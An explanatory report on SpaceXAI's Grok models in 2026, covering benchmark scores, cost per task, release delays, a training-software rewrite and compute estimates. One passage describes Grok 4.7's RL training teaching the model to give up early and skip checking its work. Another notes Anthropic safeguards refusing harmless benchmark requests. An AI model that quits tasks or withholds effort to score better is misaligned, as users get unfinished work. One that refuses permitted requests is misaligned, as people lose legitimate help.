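expected share = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A lead of 10 points gives 51%, which is close to a coin toss, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

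Language models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google judge AA-Briefcase, a test built around office projects that last several weeks, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. The company uses three judges to reduce bias toward work from a judge's own model family. None of them is a Grok model, which could put Grok at a slight disadvantage, though AA-Briefcase has been one of Grok's better tests.

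Most models also have a reasoning effort setting, with levels such as low, high, xhigh and max, that controls how long the model reasons before it answers. Higher effort usually improves the score and uses more tokens. Each company defines its own levels, so "high" may mean different amounts of reasoning for different companies' models.

### July: Grok 4.5

Musk introduced Grok 4.5 as "an Opus-class model, but faster, more token-efficient and lower cost", according to Axios. The Opus model available at the time was Claude Opus 4.8.

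The independent results mostly supported him. Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI’s Grok 4.5 scores 54 to place fourth* (2026) put the model behind Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8. Its score was two points below that of Opus 4.8 and 16 points above that of Grok 4.3. Grok 4.5 cost $0.31 per task on the index, about a sixth of the $1.80 that Opus 4.8 cost at maximum effort (Artificial Analysis, 2026).

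Grok 4.5 did best on agentic work:

- **GDPval-AA** covers the work of professionals such as lawyers, nurses and financial analysts. Grok 4.5 had an Elo rating of 1543, against 1600 for Opus 4.8.
- **τ³-Banking** tests customer service conversations in which the model also has to use a bank's software. Grok 4.5 had the highest score, 33%, followed by GPT-5.5 with 31%.
- **The Coding Agent Index** combines three programming tests. Grok 4.5 scored 76, about the same as GPT-5.5 and just below Fable 5.

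In the coding comparison, Artificial Analysis ran each model in its own developer's tool: Grok Build, OpenAI's Codex or Anthropic's Claude Code. Many programmers use the models this way, but the results measure the tool along with the model, so Grok 4.5 might not do as well outside Grok Build. The models differed more in cost than in score. Grok 4.5 cost $2.49 per task, GPT-5.5 $5.07 and Fable 5 $11.80. Grok used 1.9 million tokens per task, less than a third of what either rival used.

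Its weakness was a tendency to guess. AA-Omniscience is a test of factual knowledge that allows a model to decline a question. Between Grok 4.3 and Grok 4.5, accuracy rose from 35% to 52%, but the "hallucination rate" rose from 25% to 54%. This rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions that the model did not get right. Out of 100 questions, the results work out roughly as follows:

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined |
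|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.3 | 35 | 16 | 49 |
| Grok 4.5 | 52 | 26 | 22 |

Grok 4.5 showed more knowledge than the older model, but it also gave about ten more wrong answers per hundred questions. Artificial Analysis describes this as a common pattern in larger models. For users who can't easily check the answers, the older model's caution could be more useful than the extra knowledge.

Addy Osmani, a software developer who reviewed Grok 4.5 and users' experiences with it, similarly found it useful for fast, cheap work where mistakes matter less. He wanted SpaceXAI to publish more about safety before he trusted the model more widely.

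Grok 4.5 held fourth place for only a few days. Artificial Analysis' *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 59 and the smaller GPT-5.6 Terra scored 55. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 57. By July 17, Grok 4.5 had fallen to about seventh.

### August: Grok 4.6

Grok 4.6 closed most of this gap. Coverage was enthusiastic, and Axios wrote in *Musk and Zuck make AI comebacks* (2026) that Musk and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had returned to the top tier of AI.

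SpaceXAI published these results with the model. The descriptions of the tests are added here.

| Test | What it covers | Grok 4.6 (high) | GPT-5.6 Sol (max) | Claude Fable 5 (max) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Index | Composite score | 61 | 61 | 62 |
| GDPval-AA v2 | Professional work, Elo | 1753 | 1728 | 1741 |
| AA-Briefcase | Long office projects, Elo | 1577 | 1502 | 1574 |
| APEX-Agents | Professional services | 57.5% | 56.7% | 59.2% |
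| Harvey LAB | Legal work | 15.8% | 2.5% | 11.3% |
| CursorBench 3.2 | Programming | 69.9% | 67.2% | 70.5% |
| FrontierCode 1.1 | Changes to open-source programs | 61.3% | 60.6% | 63.6% |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | Software engineering | 65.9% | 73% | 70% |
| Terminal-Bench 3.0 | Jobs done by typing commands | 26% | 34.6% | 34.1% |

SpaceXAI copied the first three rows of its table from independent tests run by Artificial Analysis. For rivals, it used the best score that the developer or a public leaderboard had reported. This favors the rivals, but it also means that the scores within a row come from different testers using different agent harnesses.

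The Elo leads are very small. Grok 4.6 led Fable 5 by 12 points on GDPval-AA, which corresponds to winning 52% of comparisons, and Artificial Analysis treats the two as statistically tied. On legal tasks, Grok 4.6 had a large lead over GPT-5.6 Sol but still failed more than four out of five.

SpaceXAI left the strongest rival, Claude Opus 5, out of the table. Opus 5 had come out in July and led the index with 63. Artificial Analysis also placed it ahead of Grok 4.6 on GDPval-AA and AA-Briefcase, both of which Grok 4.6 led in the table. SpaceXAI was still correct that Grok 4.6 matched GPT-5.6 Sol on the index.

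How the models compared on Terminal-Bench depended heavily on the difficulty of the test. On version 2.1, which the index used in August, Grok 4.6 scored 88.4% and Opus 5 scored 89%. When several models score this high, the test leaves little room to tell them apart. On the harder version 3.0, Grok 4.6 solved about a quarter of the tasks, while both rivals in the table solved about a third. An index with harder tests might therefore rank the models differently.

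Anthropic's safeguards also complicate the comparison with Fable 5. They flag some requests, including harmless ones from benchmarks, and the model does not answer them. A tester can count these tasks as failures or send them to a fallback model, here the older Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, a DeepLearning.AI article, Fable 5 fell back to the older model on roughly 8% of the index's tasks when Artificial Analysis tested it before launch. Its score of 62 therefore reflects the service customers get rather than what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards. The one-point difference from Grok 4.6 is too small to settle which model is more capable.

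Grok 4.6 scored 61 in August, five points more than Grok 4.5 scored on the same version of the benchmark. Readers who compare the launch reports could also overestimate this gain as seven points, because Grok 4.5 scored 54 in July. Artificial Analysis (2026) changed the models that grade answers and updated τ³-Banking on August 6, which raised scores slightly and brought Grok 4.5 to 56.

Grok 4.6 also cost more to run than Grok 4.5, at $0.84 per task on the index compared with $0.31. The main token prices had not changed, so most of the increase must have come from the model using more tokens. Grok 4.6 still cost less than half as much as Opus 5, which Artificial Analysis had measured at $2.03 per task in July.

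Artificial Analysis also found that Grok 4.6 took fewer turns than Opus 5 on AA-Briefcase, about 53 per task compared with about 103. A turn is one round of the model acting and reading the result. Grok also used a quarter as many input tokens, but Opus 5 produced better work.

### September: Grok 4.7

By the time SpaceXAI released Grok 4.7 on September 21, both of its main competitors had new models. On September 1, Artificial Analysis (2026) had scored Claude Fable 5.1 at 66, five points above Grok 4.6. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed. On version 4.3 of its index, released later in September, Artificial Analysis gave both Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra a score of 53.

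In its announcement SpaceXAI compared Grok 4.7 with Fable 5.1 and the older GPT-5.6 Sol. The Grok 4.7 scores are for xhigh effort unless marked, the Grok 4.6 scores for high, and the rivals' scores for max:

| Test | Grok 4.7 | Grok 4.6 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EEBench, electrical engineering | 64.0% | 53.0% | 39.4% | 56.4% |
| Harvey, legal work | 19.6% | 15.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
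| AA-Briefcase 1.1, office projects, Elo | 1657 | 1546 | 1487 | 1678 |
| DeepSWE 1.1, software engineering | 71.0% (high) | 65.2% | 72.7% | 70.0% |
| CursorBench 4.0, programming | 46.3% | 40.4% | 41.7% | 51.8% |
| HealthBench Professional, clinical reasoning | 56.7% | 48.5% | 60.5% | 62.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, jobs done by typing commands | 38.0% | 20.3% | 37.3% | 57.9% |

Grok 4.7 scored highest in electrical engineering and legal work. It was close to Fable 5.1 on office projects and DeepSWE, but clearly behind on the other three tests. The largest gap was on Terminal-Bench 4.0, whose tasks can involve software, security, science or machine learning.

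Terminal-Bench 4.0 has only 66 tasks, so each one is worth 1.5 percentage points. Grok 4.7's lead of 0.7 points over GPT-5.6 Sol is therefore less than one task and does not show which model is better. Fable 5.1's lead of 20 points equals about 13 tasks.

Artificial Analysis ran the same test independently and measured 52.0% for Fable 5.1 and 39.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. One result was several points higher than SpaceXAI's figure and the other several points lower, so SpaceXAI had not simply chosen low figures for its competitors. Differences this large between testers suggest caution about small leads anywhere in the table. Grok 4.7 trails Fable 5.1 by at least 14 points on either tester's figure.

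The more important omission is GPT-6 Astra, which appears only in charts beside the table. One chart shows Astra with a GDPval rating of 1542, well below Grok 4.7's 1695. But Astra had the top score, 59.1%, in Artificial Analysis's run of Terminal-Bench 4.0, so a column for it would have shown Grok 4.7 about 21 points behind another rival on that test.

The legal results are a good reason not to treat one test as a measure of a whole profession. Fable 5 scored 11.3% in SpaceXAI's August table, while the newer Fable 5.1 scored 6.7% in September. Fable 5.1 did better than Fable 5 on the general index, so either it became worse at this kind of legal work or the scores depend heavily on how the test is set up. Grok's lead is large enough that it would remain despite some of this variation. Grok also led in August, and each new version has scored higher than the last.

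Cursor, which makes CursorBench, already belonged to SpaceX when Grok 4.7 came out. Cursor also helped train the Grok models, so the benchmark may resemble their training tasks even if none of the test tasks were in the training data. CursorBench is therefore weaker evidence in Grok's favour than an outside test. Its result for Fable 5.1 is more credible, because Cursor had no commercial interest in placing Anthropic's model first.

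SpaceXAI also tested safeguards with its own benchmark, HackerBench, which covers risky and malicious requests about computer security. Grok 4.7 let through 3.3% of the risky requests on subjects that also have legitimate uses. SpaceXAI says this was the highest level of safety on the benchmark and that the model rarely blocked legitimate security work.

Reasoning effort affects the comparison between Grok versions more than the comparison with rivals. SpaceXAI tested the other companies' models at their maximum effort settings, so low effort did not reduce their scores. But it compared Grok 4.7 at xhigh with Grok 4.6 at high, so the difference in their scores combines the improvement in the model with the effect of longer reasoning.

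Artificial Analysis has since tested both models at xhigh effort. Grok 4.7 scored 35 on version 5 of the company's index and Grok 4.6 scored 31, according to Artificial Analysis' *SpaceXAI*. At low effort, Grok 4.7 also scored 31, and it cost $2.92 per task, compared with $4.68 for Grok 4.6 at xhigh. For someone who was satisfied with Grok 4.6, getting the same score for less money is probably the most useful improvement in the new version.

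### The position in early December

Grok 4.7 has fallen well behind the leading models since September. Google took first place on October 28 with Gemini 4 Carbon, according to an Artificial Analysis news item. Sometime later, Artificial Analysis' *LLM Leaderboard* showed Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Opus 5.5 at the top, followed by GPT-6 Astra.

Anthropic and OpenAI replaced their flagships in November. Artificial Analysis scored Claude Fable 5.2 at 65, and on November 17 it ranked OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra second. The next day it reported that Gemini 4 Neon slightly outperformed Gemini 4 Carbon at a lower cost per task.

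That leaves Grok 4.7 about 30 points behind Fable 5.2. It also trails the older Fable 5.1, which has 50 points on Artificial Analysis' page *Claude Fable 5.1*. That page probably uses version 5 of the index, because the model's score and cost there differ from the September results on version 4.3. Gemini 4 Carbon ranked above Fable 5.1 on the leaderboard, so it must also have at least 50 points if the leaderboard used the same version.

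Grok 4.6 was still in fourth or fifth place on September 1, but its score is now 13 points below the median of 44 for comparable models, according to Artificial Analysis' *Grok 4.6*. Grok 4.7 is also below that median.

SpaceXAI's lead over the best open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, was already small in August. Grok 4.6 scored just ahead of one of them, Kimi K3. On version 4.3 in September, the strongest open-weight models were Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3, which is also Chinese. Artificial Analysis ranked both above GLM-5.3 Flash, which scored 42, so each scored at least that much. Grok 4.6 was not among the six leading models that Artificial Analysis listed, the lowest of which scored 47. The order of Grok and the open-weight models could therefore easily have changed.

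Grok 4.6 still had an advantage over GLM-5.3 in some office work. AutomationBench-AA, a new test in version 4.3, measures whether a model can complete business processes across several programs, such as email, spreadsheets and customer records. A model scores zero on a task if it breaks any of the rules. Grok 4.6 scored 66.7%, compared with 62.2% for GLM-5.3 and 68.5% for GPT-6 Astra.

### Why Grok fell further than Fable on the new index

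Part of Grok's decline came from new competitors, but part came from the tests. This can be seen by following models that did not change:

| Model | September 1 | Version 4.3, September | Version 5, November |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 66 | 53 | 50 (version inferred) |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63 | 51 | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61 | 47 | – |
| Grok 4.6 | 61 | Probably 47 or less | 31 |

Fable 5.1's score fell 16 points between the first and last columns, while Grok 4.6's fell 30. Fable 5.1's lead grew from 5 points to 19, even though Artificial Analysis tested Grok 4.6 at higher effort in November.

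The new index has harder tests in the areas where Grok was already weaker. According to Artificial Analysis, programming and science now each make up a quarter of the score. Terminal-Bench and a related test of scientific research together account for 25%. FrontierCode 2.0, in which models make changes to real open-source programs, accounts for another 15%. GDPval-AA, one of Grok 4.6's best tests, counted for 10% in version 4.3 but is no longer in the index.

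The results suggest a real difference in ability on the hardest technical work, which the older tests were too easy to reveal. Such a fall could also occur if SpaceXAI had prepared its models for well-known public tests and they did worse on unfamiliar ones, but the evidence for this is weak, because Grok 4.6 did well on AA-Briefcase and AutomationBench-AA, which use private tasks.

A company that wants a model for customer service or office documents would learn more from the individual tests of those tasks than from an index that gives half its weight to programming and science. For such a buyer, Grok 4.7 may be closer to Fable 5.1 than their index scores of 35 and 50 suggest. On AA-Briefcase, Grok 4.7's rating was only 21 points lower, which implies a 47% chance of winning a head-to-head comparison.

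### Price per token and cost per task

SpaceXAI advertises Grok 4.7 as twice as fast as comparable models at half the price. The company has charged $2 per million input tokens and $6 per million output tokens for all three releases.

| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5, 4.6 and 4.7 | $2 | $6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (August) | $5 | $30 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (September) | $4 | $20 |
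| Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | $10 | $50 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 |

SpaceXAI's September price for GPT-5.6 Sol is lower than Artificial Analysis's August price, so OpenAI had apparently cut it in between. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a 20% price cut from Fable 5.1. Even after these cuts, Grok's prices per token are at most half its rivals'.

The price of a finished task depends on how many tokens the model uses and which kind. An agent works in many steps, and at each step the model receives the whole record of its earlier work. Most of this text is unchanged from the previous step, so the developer can cache the results of processing it and charge less for it. Grok 4.6 costs $0.50 per million cached tokens. Fable 5.1 and Fable 5.2 cost $0.20, although their other tokens are several times more expensive.

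Consider a hypothetical task that uses 5 million input tokens, 90% of them cached, and 88,000 output tokens. The ratio of output to input comes from Artificial Analysis's figures for Grok 4.6 over the whole index, while the cached share is an assumption.

| | Grok 4.6 or 4.7 | Fable 5.1 | Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.5 million cached input tokens | $2.25 | $0.90 | $0.90 |
| 0.5 million new input tokens | $1.00 | $5.00 | $4.00 |
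| 88,000 output tokens | $0.53 | $4.40 | $3.52 |
| **Total** | **$3.78** | **$10.30** | **$8.42** |

The Grok 4.7 figures assume the same cache price as for Grok 4.6. Grok's output tokens cost about an eighth as much as Fable 5.1's, but the complete task costs more than a third as much. Cached text makes up 60% of Grok's bill, and cached tokens are the only kind for which SpaceXAI charges more than Anthropic. If Grok needs twice as many tokens of every kind, the task's cost rises to $7.56, not far below Fable 5.2's.

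Artificial Analysis found that Grok 4.7 cost $7.77 per task on the index at xhigh, while Fable 5.1 cost $10.85, probably on the same version of the index. Grok was therefore 28% cheaper, although SpaceXAI advertises it at half the price, and it scored 15 points lower.

GPT-6 Astra may be cheaper than Grok 4.7. On version 4.3, Astra cost $3.26 per task, 43% of Fable 5.1's $7.63. On version 5, Grok 4.7 at xhigh cost 72% as much as Fable. If Astra's cost relative to Fable's stayed about the same on version 5, Astra would cost between $4 and $5 per task.

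Grok was no longer one of the best-value models by the time Grok 4.7 came out. In August, Artificial Analysis had placed Grok 4.6 on the price-performance frontier, meaning no other model was both cheaper and at least as good. In September, it listed four companies on the frontier, and SpaceXAI was not one of them. GLM-5.3 Flash scored 42 on version 4.3 for $0.25 per task, and OpenAI's small GPT-5.6 Luna scored 38 for $0.18.

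SpaceXAI puts Grok 4.7 on the price-performance frontier too, but bases this on CursorBench 4.0 and a chart with only four rival models, which omits GPT-6 Astra and the cheap Chinese models. The claim may be correct for the models shown, but it does not show that Grok 4.7 is the best value available.

Customers can also pay more for a higher effort setting and get little benefit. Grok 4.7 scored 35 at both high and xhigh, but cost $6.18 per task at high and $7.77 at xhigh. Very long inputs can add to the cost, as with Grok 4.5, whose price doubled when an input exceeded 200,000 tokens. Grok 4.7 may have a similar surcharge, since SpaceXAI describes its prices as "starting at" $2 and $6.

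### Speed

Artificial Analysis measured 76 tokens per second for Grok 4.6 and 62 for Fable 5.1, which makes Grok about 22% faster at producing text, though a model that writes quickly can still take a long time to finish a task. SpaceXAI says it serves Grok 4.7 at the same speed as Grok 4.6. Its "twice as fast" claim must therefore refer to slower rivals than Fable 5.1 or to a different measure of speed. SpaceXAI also sells a variant with twice the output speed at twice the price.

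At the xhigh setting, Grok 4.7 took 24.3 minutes for an average task on the index, and Grok 4.6 took 12.5. The median for models comparable to Grok 4.6 is 11.7 minutes. Artificial Analysis calculates this time by dividing the output tokens per task by the output speed. If both Grok models run at the same speed, Grok 4.7 writes about twice as many tokens per task as Grok 4.6.

The extra reasoning also delays answers in ordinary use. Grok 4.7 at xhigh effort takes about a minute to begin answering, compared with half a minute for Grok 4.6. At low effort, Grok 4.7 begins after about 11 seconds and finishes an index task in 10.2 minutes.

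## What has happened to Grok 4.8 and Grok 5?

SpaceXAI had released neither model by early December. Grok 4.8 has finished pretraining and some users are testing it. It has no published benchmark results, but Musk rates it below Claude Opus 5.5. Grok 5 missed a release planned for the first quarter of 2026. Musk's latest forecast points to a release in January or February 2027, and he has not said whether Grok 5 will be the 6T model, the 10T model or something else.

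### Grok 4.8

Almost everything known about Grok 4.8 comes from Musk's posts. On September 14 he said that the 2.5T model would finish training that week and start RL, IT之家 reported. On November 10 he said that it had entered RL after pretraining, according to EconoTimes' *Musk Says Grok 4.8 Enters Reinforcement Learning Before Limited Rollout* (2026). It would be odd to announce this as news if RL had already been running for eight weeks, so probably either pretraining took longer than Musk expected or something delayed the model between the two stages. However, he did not say in November when RL had begun, so the two statements could both be true.

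Musk attributed the longer development partly to a rewrite of the company's software. He also said the company had extensively revised its SFT examples. SFT normally comes before RL, so the revisions may also have delayed the start of RL.

Grok 4.7 had also run into trouble late in its training. Musk planned to release it on September 12, but it came out on September 21. According to IT之家, the likely reason is that the RL scoring penalized long answers too heavily, so the model stopped early on hard tasks and did not check its work carefully.

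As a hypothetical example of how that can happen, suppose a solved task scores 1 and every 100,000 tokens used subtracts 0.1. A full attempt at a hard task uses 400,000 tokens and succeeds 30% of the time, so its average score is 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Giving up after 20,000 tokens scores −0.02, so RL trains the model to give up. With a quarter of the penalty, the full attempt averages 0.2 and is better than giving up. Checking finished work also uses tokens, so a heavy penalty discourages it too.

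Musk planned to give Grok Bot users limited access to Grok 4.8 in the week of November 10, while RL was still running. A developer can do this by releasing a saved copy of the model and replacing it with newer ones as training continues. 新智元 reported in early December that several versions were in beta, which would fit this approach.

*xAI Weekly* (2026), a newsletter from the consultancy Big Hat Group, noted on November 29 that Grok 4.8 still had no public model ID, price, benchmark result or release date. A model ID is the name a program uses to request a particular model from the developer's servers. Without one, outside developers can't build on the model, and independent testers can't run their benchmarks on it in the usual way.

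The only evidence of Grok 4.8's quality is therefore Musk's opinion. He said its evaluation scores were improving during RL and called it a major departure from Grok 4.7, but added that its current state did not impress him. When a user asked whether it could beat Opus 5.5, he said it was "not as good" and called the Anthropic model a masterpiece, according to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Admits Grok 4.8 Is 'Not as Good' as Anthropic Rival* (2026).

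This fits Musk's September forecast. In IT之家's *马斯克放话：Grok 4.9或能与Astra/Fable同级、Grok 5有望实现AGI* (2026), he put Grok 4.7 at about the level of Claude Opus 5 and said its handling of images and other media still needed fixing. He expected Grok 4.8 to be clearly better, but thought Grok 4.9 might be the one to match OpenAI's Astra or Anthropic's Fable, so he did not expect Grok 4.8 to catch the leaders. He thought Grok 5 might surpass everything then available. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released newer versions of Astra and Fable, and a Grok 4.9 that only matched the September versions would now be behind them.

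The wait for Grok 4.8 has also been longer than the gaps between the summer's releases. SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 five weeks after Grok 4.5, and Grok 4.7 less than six weeks after that. By December 5, almost eleven weeks had passed since Grok 4.7 without another numbered model.

### The software rewrite

RL needs two kinds of program. A training program runs the model on text, calculates how to change each parameter and makes the changes. An inference engine only generates text. It generates the attempts that are scored during RL, and the same kind of program generates answers to users' questions once the model is finished.

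SpaceXAI had used JAX and SGLang, two widely used open-source systems, and replaced them with its own systems in C and C++:

- **JAX** is a Python library from Google, used mainly for the learning. An engineer writes the model's calculation as a series of formulas. JAX automatically derives the further formulas needed to work out the parameter changes, translates everything into machine code and can divide the work among many chips.
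- **SGLang** is an inference engine. It groups requests so that the chips can process many of them at once. If several requests begin with the same text, it processes that text once and keeps the result in memory.

EconoTimes reports that the new systems are used for reinforcement learning and inference. 新智元 reports that the rewrite also covered training, which agrees with Musk's statement in September that Grok 4.8 was being trained on the new software. Musk said the rewrite took about six to eight months. The team included engineers who had written software for SpaceX's Starlink satellite internet service and Starship rocket.

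Switching to C and C++ does little to speed up the arithmetic itself, because JAX already compiles the model's calculation into machine code and SGLang uses specialized chip code for its heaviest work. More time is lost outside the arithmetic, while chips wait for data from other chips, for their next instruction or for someone to replace a broken machine. Engineers who write the whole system can design it for one company's chips and network instead of everyone's.

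Such delays matter most when each step is short. If a chip takes 10 milliseconds to calculate the next token and then waits 2 milliseconds for the controlling program, removing the wait makes generation 20% faster. A training step on a large cluster can take several seconds, so saving 2 milliseconds would make little difference. Training would gain more from faster communication and quicker recovery from failures. If these raised a run's utilization from 20% to 30%, a 60-day run would take 40 days.

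RL could also become more stable, because a company that writes both the learning program and the inference engine can make their calculations match. The two programs use the same parameters, but they may round numbers at different points and so calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences build up over long texts. If the learning program's probability is 0.1% lower for every token, its probability for a 1,000-token answer is only 37% of the inference engine's. In practice the errors go in both directions and partly cancel out, but large mismatches can still disrupt training because RL uses these probabilities to calculate how far to change the parameters.

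The most obvious drawback of the rewrite is delay. If it set the next model back two months and then saved 20 days on every run, the company would need three consecutive runs to make up the lost time.

A rewrite can also introduce errors that are hard to notice. Without JAX, engineers have to build their own system for deriving the parameter changes or write the formulas by hand. A mistake there may not crash the program. The model may still learn, but less well, and the engineers may blame the data or the model's design. Experiments can also take longer to prepare, since a change that takes a few lines in JAX may need much more work in C++. SpaceXAI also has to write its own support for new chips and techniques, which it could previously have taken from outside contributors.

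Musk expects new models to benefit from the rewrite gradually, but he does not appear to have published speed measurements from before and after it. Comparing Grok 4.8 with Grok 4.7 won't isolate the rewrite's effect, because the two models also differ in size and SFT data.

### Grok 5's missed dates

In November 2025, Musk spoke about Grok 5 by video link at the investor Ron Baron's conference, and The Singju Post published a transcript. According to 新智元, he described a 6-trillion-parameter model that would work with text, images, video and audio, understand live video and build its own tools. He had also promised that it would be the smartest AI in the world on every measure, by a significant margin.

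| Date of statement | What Musk or SpaceX said | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Training would start in September 2025 | The first chips at Colossus 2 began running around October |
| Late 2025 | Release in the first quarter of 2026 | No release |
| April 8, 2026 | A 6T and a 10T model were in training | Neither released by early December |
| May 20, 2026 | Grok 5 was in training at Colossus 2 (prospectus) | No announced end of training |
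| August 4, 2026 | Release before the end of 2026 | Not released by early December |
| November 10, 2026 | Grok 5 should pass Opus 5.5, perhaps in two or three months | Forecast runs to between about January 10 and February 10, 2027 |

The first row does not show when training actually began. A run that started on time in September 2025 would have had to use Colossus 1 or rented chips, because Colossus 2 was not yet operating.

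The last two forecasts are difficult to reconcile, and it seems more likely that Grok 5 has slipped into 2027 than that SpaceXAI will release it in December. The company could release it in December and improve it until it passed Opus 5.5 early in the new year, but Musk would then be planning to launch a flagship weaker than a rival he had just praised.

Musk's record this year is also a reason for some caution about the new dates. Grok 4.6 was about five days late and Grok 4.7 nine days late, but he had announced their dates when the models were close to completion. Grok 4.5, which he planned further ahead, was about six weeks late. Grok 5 has already missed its first-quarter target by more than eight months.

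Beating Opus 5.5 would no longer be enough to take first place, because Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis index in November. 新智元 also reports that people were sharing samples from what they believed to be Opus 5.6, a model Anthropic had not confirmed.

At the 2025 conference, Musk gave Grok 5 about a 10% chance of achieving artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined term for AI that can do almost any intellectual work a person can. In September 2026, when a user asked how close Grok 4.8 was to AGI, he replied that Grok 5 would be AGI. That sounds more confident than 10%, but he gave no new probability or test the model would have to pass.

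### What became of the 6T and 10T runs?

Musk has not announced that either run finished, restarted or ended early. He described Grok 5 as a 6T model in 2025, which is the best reason to connect it with the 6T run. But a larger model was added to the list in April, and he may have given that model the name instead. 新智元 notes that the company has not officially announced Grok 5's final size, active parameters or training compute.

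If the runs went roughly to plan, even the 10T model finished pretraining around June, leaving five months or more for the later stages. Grok 4.5 was released at most ten weeks after its pretraining ended. RL takes longer for a much larger model because the model is slower to run, but five months would still be a long time unless there was some other problem.

The runs may also have gone more slowly. Colossus 2 had limited room for two large models in the spring, when several smaller ones were sharing the site. SpaceXAI has since trained at least two new base models, for Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8, and both took up chips that the larger runs could have used.

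A restart would also explain the delay, though no direct evidence shows that one took place. The company was building new training software while the large runs were in progress, and it may have decided to start again with better data or a better design. The new software would not by itself have required a restart, since engineers can convert a model's saved parameters to a new format and continue training. There was enough computing power for a second attempt. Pretraining that would take 60 days on 220,000 chips would take 30 to 45 days on all the chips that SpaceX probably had left at the site in late September, so it could have finished before the date Musk forecast for Grok 5.

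SpaceXAI could also have dropped one of the models, as it apparently did with the two 1T models from the same list. It seems less likely to have dropped both, because Musk was still forecasting Grok 5's performance in November. But his forecast doesn't show that either April run continued. Grok 4.7 and Grok 4.8 have sizes that were not on the April list, and the same could be true of Grok 5.

### SpaceX's engineering data

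On SpaceX's August 4 earnings call, Musk said that the company planned to train Grok 5 on all the data it had produced over about 25 years, according to 新智元. He wanted to create the world's best AI engineer.

As with Cursor's records of programming work, a model could learn from the whole process, including failed designs, test results and the reasons for each change. SpaceX could also turn old problems into RL tasks, for example by giving the model the measurements from a failed test and scoring whether it finds the cause that engineers later confirmed.

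Musk's earlier plan for a smaller model excluded material covered by US export rules. If the company keeps that exclusion, it won't use literally "all" the data, and some of the most useful records could be left out.

The written part of the archive may also be small by pretraining standards. If 5,000 employees had each written a million tokens a year for 24 years, they would have produced 120 billion tokens, about 1% of xAI's reported minimum of 10 trillion for Grok 4.5. Measurements from rockets and satellites could take up far more storage, but a language model learns little from long series of sensor readings unless someone connects them to an explanation.

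A small, specialized collection is better suited to supplemental training, where it can make up a larger share of the data. Supplemental training would also fit the timing. In May, more than two months before the earnings call, SpaceX had described Grok 5 as already in training. The archive could have been part of pretraining from the start only if SpaceX had begun adding it before Musk announced the plan, or restarted the run.

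## Why did the largest training site not produce the leading model?

Colossus 2 was the largest training site, but SpaceXAI probably had only about a third as much total computing power as OpenAI, both at the end of 2025 and in mid-2026. SpaceXAI also started late on coding data, and Grok trails most on hard programming tasks. These two explanations have the best support. The late expansion of Colossus 2 also accounts for some of the gap. SpaceX began renting chips to Anthropic too late for this to have held back Grok 4.5. Poor use of the chips and the loss of xAI's founders probably did some harm, but nobody outside the company can tell how much.

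### The full site came too late for most of the training

Colossus 2 became clearly larger than Anthropic's main site only in mid-June 2026, after xAI had finished pretraining the base of Grok 4.5 and 4.6. Anthropic's site, Project Rainier, is a campus in Indiana that Amazon built for Anthropic and filled with its own Trainium chips. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), Rainier had the equivalent of about 470,000 H100s at the end of 2025 and gained around 200,000 more in the first half of 2026. Colossus 2 had 278,000 in January and 556,000 in April, then doubled again in mid-June.

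Some analysts had expected the site to matter sooner. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou wrote in *xAI's Colossus 2* that xAI was positioned to overtake most rivals in computing power. They expected it to be training large models at the site early in 2026, provided it could raise the money for the chips.

The delay doesn't explain everything. xAI trained Grok 4.5 on tens of thousands of chips when the site had 220,000, so more chips would have changed little unless xAI had also chosen a bigger model or a longer run. Grok 4.7 was probably trained partly on the enlarged site and was still clearly behind Claude Fable 5.1. The delay best explains the absence of the 6T and 10T models, which needed the space most, though it is a weaker explanation in December than it was in July.

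### One site is not a company's whole compute

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google spread their work over many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) compares all the chips, owned or rented, that the five developers can use for research, training and serving users. The estimates below are for December 2025, in H100-equivalents, and the last column is calculated from the medians.

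| Developer | Median estimate | 90% range | Relative to SpaceXAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 | 2.8 times |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 | 2.6 times |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 | 1.9 times |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 | 1.6 times |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 | – |

SpaceXAI's range is the narrowest because SpaceX has published chip counts for its sites. Google and Meta don't disclose how much of their computing power goes to their AI labs, so Epoch AI had to guess the share. Even so, the bottom of Anthropic's range is above the top of SpaceXAI's. Epoch AI's documentation gives a slightly higher figure for SpaceXAI, 635,000, which does not change the ranking.

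Colossus 2 supplied less than half of SpaceXAI's total that month. Most of the rest came from Colossus 1, with a little from other sites and rented cloud capacity. Colossus 2 was about a sixth the size of OpenAI's whole fleet.

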